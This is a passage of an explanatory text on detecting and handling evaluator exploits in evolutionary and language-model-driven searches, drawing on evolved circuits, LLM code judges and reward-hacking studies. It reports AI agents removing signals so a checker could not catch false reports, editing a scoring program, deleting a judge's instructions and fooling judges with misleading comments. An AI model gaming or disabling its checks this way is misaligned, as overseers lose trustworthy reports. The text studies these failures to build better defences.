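Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At 31.2°C, about the temperature during the search, the circuit gave a steady output for every frequency below 1.6 kHz or above 4.5 kHz, so both tones were well within these ranges. At 43.0°C the output for the higher tone sometimes dropped briefly to zero, and at 23.5°C the output for the lower tone sometimes jumped.

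In measurements, the circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range that occurred during the search and made brief errors a few degrees outside it. Lehman and colleagues overstate its sensitivity when they write that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature.

Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location, and after 100 more generations the search had restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

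Whether this counts as an exploit depends on the task. The circuit is a sound and very compact solution for a device that will always use the same part of the same chip at a steady temperature. It counts as an exploit if a factory will copy the design onto thousands of chips, because its score depends on accidental properties of one chip. Thompson deliberately left the search free to use those properties.

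#### Looking inside

Thompson and Paul Layzell later described several methods for analysing such circuits. An analyst can measure signals inside the circuit, or change its temperature, supply voltage or input. Simulating the circuit, or rebuilding it from separate components, shows whether it relies on properties of the original chip. Power consumption and radio emissions reveal activity that is hard to measure directly. Studying the circuit's ancestors may also help, because a trick is often easier to see when it first appears than after thousands of generations of refinement.

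They found that the circuit's output changed only at the end of a high pulse in the input, and settled within 200 nanoseconds. To respond correctly, the circuit had to retain some trace of how long the pulse had lasted. Yet they could find no activity during the pulse after the circuit's logic settled, which took about 20 nanoseconds. Power consumption fell to the resting level, and a detector built to catch very short signals picked up none.

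Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. The first ancestor that responded to frequency had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which didn't respond. The timing therefore seems to depend on some physical property of the chip not shown in the diagram, perhaps a stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges.

The analysis accounted for the effect of the cells that seemed unconnected. They lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and changing those signals' delays in a simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells.

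Measuring a circuit can disturb it. In one circuit that told tones apart, connecting some internal signals to an outside pin changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working, so the analysts could trust only measurements taken while it still did so correctly.

### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell's radio receiver passed its evaluation because the evaluator measured too briefly. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, explain how they scored networks of ten transistors that were supposed to oscillate at 25 kHz. The evaluator averaged 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart, a window of 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

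*a* + *k* × (lowest frequency / highest frequency) × (*T* − |*T* − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the signal, *f* its average frequency, *T* the target frequency and *k* a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. Layzell had included the signal's strength because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search needed some reward for producing any signal, even noise.

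Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target, with signals of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, showed fluctuating signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts. These circuits were acting as radio receivers, amplifying signals from nearby computers. Measuring each leading circuit for a full second would have taken little time and would probably have revealed the fluctuation.

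A radio needs an aerial, so Bird and Layzell looked for one. They found that the search had connected the metal tracks of the circuit board to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the circuit very sensitive. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near and stayed high until the hand moved away. An auditor could test for a radio directly by switching off the computers or putting the circuit in a metal box, because a real oscillator should keep running.

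#### Changing the surroundings

Some other circuits from the same laboratory worked only with the oscilloscope plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Bird and Layzell confirmed this in a simulation, where adding a resistor in place of the oscilloscope made the circuit work. An auditor should therefore also score a circuit with the measuring instruments disconnected, because it may work only when they are connected.

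Some of the real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. But when the researchers reloaded the design, it ran with the iron on or off, so it did not need the iron. It failed only if they set the switches in a different order while loading it. The circuit seems to have relied on an electrical charge left by the original order, and the disturbance from the iron could upset that charge. The researchers had to test several more changes to find out what the circuit depended on.

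### Language models that read code

An auditor can read a program's code directly, unless the work is hidden in precompiled instructions, as in some *SOL-ExecBench* submissions. Signs of an exploit include code that checks for the exact size of the test data, looks up the scoring code or returns a stored answer. A long search produces too much code for people to read, so several projects use language models to read it.

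#### Vesper

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* tested the search system Vesper in May 2026 with and without the agent that inspects each candidate's code and bars flagged candidates from breeding. The task was to place 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Each run could use up to 40 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini did all the inspections. The table gives average counts and best scores from two runs with each set-up.

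| Model that wrote the programs | Inspection | Candidates | Flagged | Best score reported | Best score no higher than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

Inspection kept the absurd scores out, but discarding every score above 3 after the run gave the same best result. The inspected runs with the stronger model used about a third more tokens per candidate, so they tried fewer candidates. When that model also had access to a database of earlier attempts, the inspector flagged 16.6% of its candidates, and the best score was lower with inspection (2.63110) than without it (2.63599).

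The exploits evidently didn't ruin the runs that had no inspection, even though programs with exploits could become parents. This may be because the system kept five separate populations and drew 30% of parents from the bottom 80% by score, which would have given programs without exploits a chance to become parents too. Two runs are too few to show that this outcome is reliable.

For this task, arithmetic gives a better check than a language model. The circles' areas can't add up to more than 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. The sum therefore can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. A few lines of code can also check the coordinates for overlaps, which would catch even an exploit that raises the score only modestly. An inspector is more useful for tasks where no such check exists.

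The stronger model produced more flagged programs, and *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* concludes that inspection becomes more necessary as models improve. That is plausible, but the comparison covers two models from one company on one problem. The inspector's accuracy is also unknown, so it may have flagged some sound programs and missed some exploits.

#### Two judges and 453 programs

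Zhang and colleagues used language models to look for exploits that had passed KernelBench-Verified's hidden tests. They gave each of the 453 winning programs that still ran faster than PyTorch to two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which worked separately. Each judge received the reference program, the submitted code and the measured gains in speed and memory, and classified the program as legitimate, one of three kinds of exploit, or uncertain.

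| Verdict | Programs |
|---|---|
| Cleared by both | 405 |
| Flagged only by GPT-5.5 | 34 |
| Flagged only by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 |
| Flagged by both, exploit on review | 4 |
| Flagged by both, legitimate on review | 2 |

The two judges gave the same verdict on 91% of the programs, but mainly because both cleared nearly all of them. At least one judge flagged 48 programs, and both flagged only six of those.

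The two legitimate programs used fixed loop lengths, 64 in one and 128 in the other, that matched the sizes in the task. The benchmark allows this tuning, but the judges' instructions told them to consider whether a program was correct for arbitrary inputs, not just for the shapes in the test. Both judges raised a false alarm by following these instructions, so the instructions need to state which inputs a program has to handle.

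Two of the four exploits were the program that matched targets with rows instead of columns and the one that stopped multiplying once a product reached zero. The third program had to rescale a long vector to length 1. The vector consisted of 32 shorter ones, each already of length 1, so its length should be √32. The program always divided by √32 instead of calculating the actual length, which gives a wrong answer if one of the shorter vectors is zero. The fourth program started a network's memory at zero, whereas the reference used random numbers. After 512 steps the starting values hardly affected the output, and the change made the program only 2% faster.

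Zhang and colleagues call the last case borderline. Only the program that confused rows with columns would give wrong answers on a wide range of ordinary inputs. So the count of four is a poor measure of how many programs were unfit for use, and it depends on how the reviewers classified borderline cases.

Some of the programs that only one judge flagged may matter more. According to Zhang and colleagues, the eight that only Claude flagged contained incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the permitted error. The 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged mostly differed from the reference in special cases, such as values that aren't numbers. The paper doesn't count any of these 42 as exploits, but an engineer planning to use one of the eight would want to know about the incorrect algebra.

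Requiring both judges to flag a program reduces false alarms but misses more exploits. When choosing which programs a person should read, it is safer to include any that either judge flags, which here would have meant reading 48 programs instead of 453. The review covered only the six that both judges flagged, so the number of exploits among the 405 that both cleared is unknown.

A judge's explanation is often more useful than its verdict because it can suggest a test. If the explanation is that a program assumes positive numbers, the auditor can run it on negative ones. Zhang and colleagues propose automating this by having a language model read each program, identify its likely weaknesses and write inputs that would expose them. The auditor then doesn't have to trust the judge, because running the program on those inputs shows whether it fails.

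To remove the four exploits, the researchers asked the models to write the programs again without seeing the test inputs or exact sizes. None of the old exploits returned. But hiding the sizes also prevents legitimate tuning, and someone had to write a new description of the inputs for each task by hand. The method may also help less in an evolutionary search, because the scores can reveal information about the inputs.

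#### When the judge is wrong

Judges do best on short programs with clear requirements. On the unambiguous programming-contest problems in *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known exploits. *EvilGenie* predicts that exploits will be harder to detect in larger bodies of code with more complex goals. Many judges also missed exploits on a problem with an incorrect test case.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that explanations around the code could fool judges, as could comments or printed messages that made an exploit seem innocent. An auditor can remove all of this text before the judge reads the program. It is better still to have the judge assess both versions, because if the verdict changes when only this text is removed, the judge was relying on it.

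If a judge's verdict feeds into the score, a search can exploit the judge like any other part of the evaluator. Dharna and colleagues cite work by Pourcel and colleagues, who built the puzzle-generating system ACES, as evidence that language models can manipulate a labelling system to make their performance look better. One precaution is to keep a second judge, with different instructions, that takes no part in the search.

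An engineer can measure a judge's accuracy by giving it programs known to be either exploits or sound. Catching all of 20 exploits rules out miss rates above 14% at 95% confidence, though only for exploits of the same kinds. The set should also contain sound programs that look strange, such as Hodjat's short multiplexer solution, because a judge that flags everything unusual would also catch all 20 exploits.

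### Designs that nobody can explain

Sometimes an audit finds neither an exploit nor an explanation. The ten real oscillators reached their target frequency, but Bird and Layzell couldn't work out exactly how. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit didn't oscillate. The programmable switches almost certainly played a part, but the researchers could measure only the connections to them, not the circuitry inside.

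A design can be hard to explain without using an exploit. Engineers usually divide a machine into parts with separate jobs, but evolutionary search doesn't require this, and a circuit whose parts all affect one another may have no simple description. The auditor can still measure what the design depends on. When Bird and Layzell replaced an oscillator's transistors with others of the same type, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. An engineer can decide from this figure alone that the design isn't ready for mass production.

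Thompson proposed scoring every circuit during the search on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips would run at the same time, so the search would be no slower. Circuits that depended on one chip would score badly, whether or not anyone understood how they worked. He expected this to help but couldn't promise that it would cover every combination of conditions.

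A partial explanation can also show whether a circuit is likely to keep working. A circuit with feedback can run normally for hours and then suddenly change its behaviour, and a five-second evaluation would miss this. Thompson and Layzell couldn't explain how the tone circuit measured time, but they knew that every high pulse of the input returned its logic to the same fixed state. At 1 kHz, this reset happens a thousand times a second, so a slow build-up towards failure is very unlikely.

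## Acting on exploits when the search adapts to the checks

After finding an exploit, an engineer can discard the candidate, penalise the behaviour, repair the evaluator and rerun the search, or make the check that caught the exploit part of the search. The choice affects later candidates because it changes what the search selects for.

| Response | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
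| Discard the candidate | The run is over and other good designs remain | Related candidates may use the same exploit |
| Penalise the behaviour | A little of it is tolerable, such as using some extra memory | Candidates that escape detection keep their full score |
| Repair the evaluator and rerun | The fault affects many candidates | The new run may find another fault |
| Add the check to the search | The exploit keeps coming back and the check is cheap | The search may favour exploits that the check misses |

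Discarding the design that uses the exploit is often enough when the run is over, because the engineer can audit the runners-up in order, as with the Sakana archive. If the search is still running, the evaluator keeps rewarding the exploit, so the exploit will probably return, as the untrimmed memory did in the KV-cache search.

A penalty is less effective than its size suggests when detection is unreliable. Suppose an exploit adds 30 points, and a check that catches it 20% of the time subtracts 1,000. The exploit lowers a candidate's score by 170 points on average, but if the search scores each candidate once and breeds from the best, the 80% that escape detection keep their 30-point advantage and become parents. Raising the penalty to a million points changes nothing, because the candidates that are caught already score too low to be selected. Repeating the check helps more. If the checks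 are independent, only 11% of exploiting candidates escape ten in a row.

Before rerunning a search with a repaired evaluator, the engineer should remove the exploit's descendants from the population, or restart from a generation saved before the exploit first appeared. Rescoring the old candidates with the repaired evaluator is also worthwhile, because it takes much less time than a new run and may reveal a sound design that the exploit had pushed down the ranking.

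### When a repair exposes the next fault

In William Punch's carbon study, the physicists wanted a new low-energy structure similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The search instead stacked all the atoms on one point. After the physicists patched their model to prevent this, the next run again found very low energies by violating another physical law, according to Lehman and colleagues.

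This can happen when the model has several faulty regions. Suppose there are five, each with a false energy lower than that of any real structure. The search settles in one of them. After the engineer corrects that region, the other four still have lower energies than every real structure, so the next run still favours a fault. If each run reveals one fault, the engineer needs five repairs.

A broader repair might close several regions at once. For example, the evaluator could reject any arrangement whose distances and angles lie outside the range in which the physicists had checked their model. This would exclude stacked atoms and any other faults outside that range, including ones nobody had found. It would also reject real structures with unusual spacing, so the search could not find them until someone extended the checked range.

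Some fixes hold. After Sims fixed his simulator, his creatures evolved many realistic ways of moving. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg eventually produced properly repaired programs after researchers changed its scoring or banned certain behaviours. But Qi and colleagues examined GenProg's published repairs and found that most were wrong. So even when no obvious exploits appear after a fix, there may still be some that are harder to notice.

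### How a check inside the search loses its value

Adding a check to the search, like repairing the evaluator, removes some exploits and leaves others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 high-scoring candidates use exploits, and a language-model judge catches 90 of them. If the engineer uses the judge once, after the run, 10 of the remaining 910 candidates, or about 1%, still use exploits.

In the search, those 10 candidates can become parents. If they outscore the candidates that don't use exploits, their descendants can fill the population within a few generations. Every candidate then uses an exploit that the judge can't detect, so the judge flags nothing and the run appears free of exploits.

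*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in language model training, where models and their evaluators adapt to each other and often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

The judge was 90% accurate on the candidates the engineer tested it on, but not on those the search produced later. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers AI agents that act in the physical world, recommends testing judges on the programs a search produces as well as on a fixed set of examples. It found no study that measured how many of the changes accepted by a complete search loop later failed an independent check.

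*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) describes an optimiser that modified a hypothesis-generating system to get higher scores from a language-model judge. The scores rose, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by 46–68%. An earlier screen of 72 runs had already found that the judge tended to give higher novelty marks to hypotheses that were less likely to be true in the first place (a correlation of −0.58). An engineer can run a similar screen before adding a judge to a search.

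A second judge, a model from another company, rated the optimised hypotheses as more novel but lower in quality in all six comparisons, and the total score it gave rose only slightly or not at all. The result comes from a single run of the optimiser, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a more extreme case. An optimiser rewrote a judge's instructions to improve its ratings of software, and in an early prototype it deleted them. With nothing to grade against, the judge returned ordinary prose without any ratings. The paper recommends rejecting anything that breaks a mechanical rule, even if the judge approves it. For the KV-cache programs, any list that exceeded the budget would be rejected regardless of the judge's rating.

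Removing known exploits from the search is still worthwhile despite these problems, because they could take over the population and waste the run. Vesper does this by barring flagged candidates from breeding, and hacker-fixer loops do it by hardening the evaluator. But a check used in either way is no longer independent evidence about the winner, so the engineer needs another check that has played no part in the search.

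### Ofria's organisms

Charles Ofria encountered this problem with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for limited space. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster, so they could copy themselves sooner. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand frequent mutations. Mutations that made organisms replicate faster would have confused the results, so he tried to eliminate all of them.

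Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and kept the rest in the population. Replication rates should therefore never have risen. They stayed constant at first but later began to climb.

Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They appeared not to replicate in the test, so the system let them through, and in the main environment they replicated faster than their ancestors had. Organisms with a mutation that happened to tie replication to the inputs could pass the check and outbreed the others without knowing they were in a test.

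Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now used the random inputs to perform the rewarding tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could benefit from the tasks.

A simple model shows why such organisms do well. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability *p*, and its benefit is proportional to *p*. It passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected benefit is proportional to

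*p*(1 − *p*),

which is largest when *p* is one half. If the organism has to pass *k* independent tests, the expression becomes *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*, which is largest at *p* = 1/(*k* + 1). Ten tests would favour organisms that perform the task about 9% of the time. Their expected benefit would be 3.5% of the full amount, compared with 25% for the best strategy against one test. More tests therefore make the behaviour rarer and less rewarding without eliminating it.

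Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer escape removal by replicating slowly when measured and quickly when competing, because the system now measured how fast they replicated while competing.

Comparing an organism with all its ancestors also catches gains that are too small to notice one at a time. If each generation replicates 0.5% faster than the last, comparing parents with their offspring may reveal nothing suspicious, but after 100 generations the organisms replicate 65% faster than the original.

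Engineers can use the same approach when software can measure the important quantity every time a design runs. For example, a program that manages a language model's memory might exceed its budget only on rare inputs that no test contains. The surrounding software can count the entries the program keeps on each call and reject any list that exceeds the budget. This helps less when even one failure is unacceptable, as with software that brakes a landing aircraft.

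### Behaviour that appears only sometimes

When a check can't run during real use, the engineer has to rely on repeated tests beforehand. By the same calculation as for failed attacks on an evaluator, a behaviour that appears in a fraction *r* of independent runs has probability (1 − *r*)^*n* of not appearing in *n* tests.

A design that shows a behaviour in half of its runs will pass ten tests for it only about 0.1% of the time, so ten clean tests are strong evidence that a single candidate doesn't have such a behaviour. But if a search produces 1,000 variants that all behave this way and tests each one ten times, about one will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 62%. If the search breeds from the variants that pass, the next generation can inherit the behaviour.

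Rarer behaviours are much harder to catch. A behaviour that appears in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 tests. About 300 clean runs rule out rates above 1% at 95% confidence, but a program that handles a million requests a day could still misbehave almost 10,000 times a day.

The 1% bound assumes that the engineer chose the candidate before running the tests. If the engineer instead tests 1,000 candidates 300 times each and keeps one that passes every time, the bound has to rise from about 1% to 3.2% to give 95% confidence that no candidate with a higher rate passed every test. Restoring the 1% bound would take about 985 clean runs per candidate. Choosing the winner first and then running 300 new tests on it alone takes fewer runs.

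None of these figures apply if the candidate behaves differently in tests and in real use. Repeating Ofria's first test would never have caught the organisms that stopped replicating, because its inputs never changed. Before adding more runs, an engineer should vary whatever has stayed constant in the tests, such as a clock that always starts at zero.

### Recent searches that adapted to their checks

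#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some recent searches evolve the software around a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. The system tests each new version and keeps the working ones in an archive, from which it picks parents for further changes.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from reporting the results of software tools they had never run. Their checker relied on signals that the agent's code produced when it used a tool. One version reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had removed the signals, against instructions, so the checker could no longer detect false reports. Another version scored 1.67 by reducing the false reports without this exploit.

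The evaluator gave a good score when evidence was missing, as GenProg's did when its target files disappeared. A safer evaluator would keep its own record of tool use, outside the code that the agent can change, and fail any run without that record. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent during self-modification because they found that such exploits were more frequent when the functions were visible. They don't give the rates. The perfect score shows that hiding the functions didn't prevent this exploit.

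#### Harmony Harness

In *Harmony Harness* (October 2026), Yu, Miculicich and colleagues evolved harnesses for agents that write missing code in C and C++ projects. The code must pass functional tests and withstand an attack on a known weakness. With the original harness, the code did both on 46.7% of the 30 tasks used in the search.

In one variant of the search, the language model that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error messages. The search accepted any new harness whose pass rate on the functional tests didn't fall. This variant scored 100% for both functionality and security, but when the researchers inspected the code the winning harness wrote, they found that it was not secure.

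The harness had not tampered with the grader. Each evaluation ran in a container without network access, and the system restored the scoring files after every change to a harness. In a separate test without these protections, the agent edited the scoring program and also got 100% on every measure. The protections prevented this tampering, but the search could still produce a harness that satisfied the 30 security measurements without writing secure code.

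Yu and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on these tasks and examined the harnesses it evolved. Several contained assumptions that fitted the search tasks, for example that every weakness was an attempt to read memory outside a permitted area. The table compares the security gains on the search tasks with those on 30 held-out tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash.

| Search | Gain on search tasks (percentage points) | Gain on unfamiliar tasks (percentage points) |
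|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, functionality and security combined into one score | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta-harness, an earlier method, with both goals | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| Harmony Harness, with separate scores for both goals | 36.6 | 20.0 |

Each figure is an average of three runs, but with 30 tasks, each task is worth 3.3 points, so the difference between 0 and 3.3 means little. The loss of the whole 20-point gain is harder to attribute to chance. Even the best method kept only 55% of its gain. The researchers never used the held-out tasks to select a harness, so scores on those tasks could show losses that did not appear in the search scores.

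They also added a language-model judge to the search to reject changes that fit only the search tasks. They don't show the judge which failures a change was meant to fix, because it could then justify almost any change that addressed a real failure. To test the judge, they designed a comparison between real candidates and copies with one narrow assumption deliberately added to each. The comparison also includes changes that look suspicious but work generally, to measure false alarms. They acknowledge that this comparison can test only for kinds of overfitting that somebody has thought of, so they still rely on the held-out tasks.

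#### False Frontiers

A judge can also acquire the errors of the system it evaluates. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) studied this in a pair of language models. One wrote questions and answers based on source documents, and the other, the solver, searched for the answers. The question-writer earned a reward when some, but not all, of the solver's five attempts matched the question-writer's answer, since this suggested that the question was difficult but solvable. The solver then trained on the questions and answers.

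If the question-writer got an answer wrong, the solver could learn the error and repeat it on later questions about the same document. Their agreement then counted as evidence that the answer was right. The researchers measured this with a separate language model that checked answers against the documents and never influenced the training. In the first of three rounds, the two models gave the same wrong answer in less than 0.5% of the pairs checked. By the third round, this had risen to 6.1% for the smaller models and 8.8% for the larger ones.

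The models learned by adjusting their weights, not by evolutionary search, but an evolved program and an evolved judge could reinforce each other's errors in the same way. The obvious remedy is to add a second judge, and to find out what makes one independent, the researchers replayed 3,000 saved questions with solvers trained on different data.

| Solver that judged the answers | Wrong agreement, smaller model | Wrong agreement, larger model |
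|---|---|---|
| Original solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Separate solver trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Solver trained on a random half of the questions | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Solver trained only on other documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A separate solver didn't help if it had learned from the same documents. Splitting the questions at random helped only a little, because questions about one document could end up in both halves. Wrong agreement almost disappeared when the solver hadn't learned from the document the question was about.

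Asking the same model to check each new question six times before training also had little effect, reducing wrong agreement in the third round from 6.1% to 5.7% for the smaller models and from 8.8% to 7.2% for the larger ones. These figures all depend on the checking model's accuracy, and it may share some errors with the models it checked. Even so, an engineer choosing a second judge should ask what it was trained on as well as whether it is a different program.

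### How a held-out check wears out

A held-out check stops being independent if the engineer keeps using it to make choices, because each result reveals a little about the check, even if nobody sees its questions or answers.

Suppose a held-out test has 400 yes-or-no questions, and 100 candidates answer them at random. Every candidate's true accuracy is 50%, but the scores vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the best one will score about 56%. Using only these scores and the candidates' answers, an engineer can get a higher score by reversing all the answers of each candidate that scored below 50%, then taking a majority vote of all 100. The vote gets about 65% of the 400 questions right, but it would still get only 50% on new questions, so the 15-point gain is false.

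An evolutionary search also combines parts of candidates that scored well. If the held-out score even occasionally influences which candidates become parents, the search can fit the held-out test in the same way.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied this problem in *The reusable holdout* (2015), which covers adaptive data analysis, where an analyst chooses each new question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Ordinary margins of error assume that the analyst chose all the questions in advance. In one simulation, the researchers assigned labels at random, so no method could predict them with more than 50% accuracy on new data. An analyst who repeatedly used the held-out data to choose variables still measured an accuracy above 60% on that data.

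Thresholdout limits what each use of the held-out data reveals. It compares the scores on the ordinary and held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the ordinary score, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold and limits how many times it returns a held-out score. In the simulation, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

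An engineer can apply the same idea to a search by having the held-out check report only whether its score is much lower than the search score. This protects against fitting the particular held-out tasks, but it can't reveal a fault that both evaluations share, as in the KV-cache search.

### Rationing the held-out check

The cost of using a held-out check depends on how many different designs its answers could lead the engineer to choose. Ten answers of "pass" or "fail" can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences, and each sequence could lead to a different final design. If there are *N* possible final designs and *n* independent held-out tasks, then with 95% confidence the held-out score overstates the chosen design's true success rate by at most

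√(ln(*N*/0.05) / 2*n*).

The table applies this formula to 448 tasks, the number that Evo-Bench holds back.

| How the engineer uses the check | Largest overstatement, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One final test | 5.8 points |
| Up to ten pass-or-fail tests, stopping at the first pass | 7.7 points |
| Ten pass-or-fail tests, with free choice afterwards | 10.5 points |
| Ten tests that each report the exact score | 27 points |
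| 100 pass-or-fail tests, with free choice afterwards | 28 points |

These are worst-case limits, and the actual overstatement will usually be smaller. In the worst case, ten exact scores can cause almost as much overstatement as 100 pass-or-fail results. An engineer should therefore decide before the run how many times to use the check and what it will report, and record every use. People can also pass information to the search. If someone reads the failed held-out tasks and rewrites the evaluator to handle them, those tasks have influenced the next run.

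The check also needs enough tasks to detect a gap. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a search wrote solutions to four small programming tasks. Visible tests and a language-model judge each supplied half of the score, while hidden tests measured whether the solutions were correct. But the experiment's admission rule excluded all four tasks. One was too easy for a gap to appear, and the hidden tests for the other three were too coarse to measure one.

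For some designs, the engineer can produce new tests instead of rationing old ones. For example, a generator can create new random lists for every audit of a sorting program, so adapting to earlier lists doesn't help the search. The search can still adapt to patterns in the generator, such as never repeating a number within a list. Tests that need human experts or physical trials are harder to replace, so it makes sense to save them for the few candidates that have passed everything else.

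When a held-out check exposes an exploit, the engineer can move that check into the search, where it will stop the same exploit from taking over the next run. The next winning design then needs a new held-out check, with different tasks and preferably a different measure of success.
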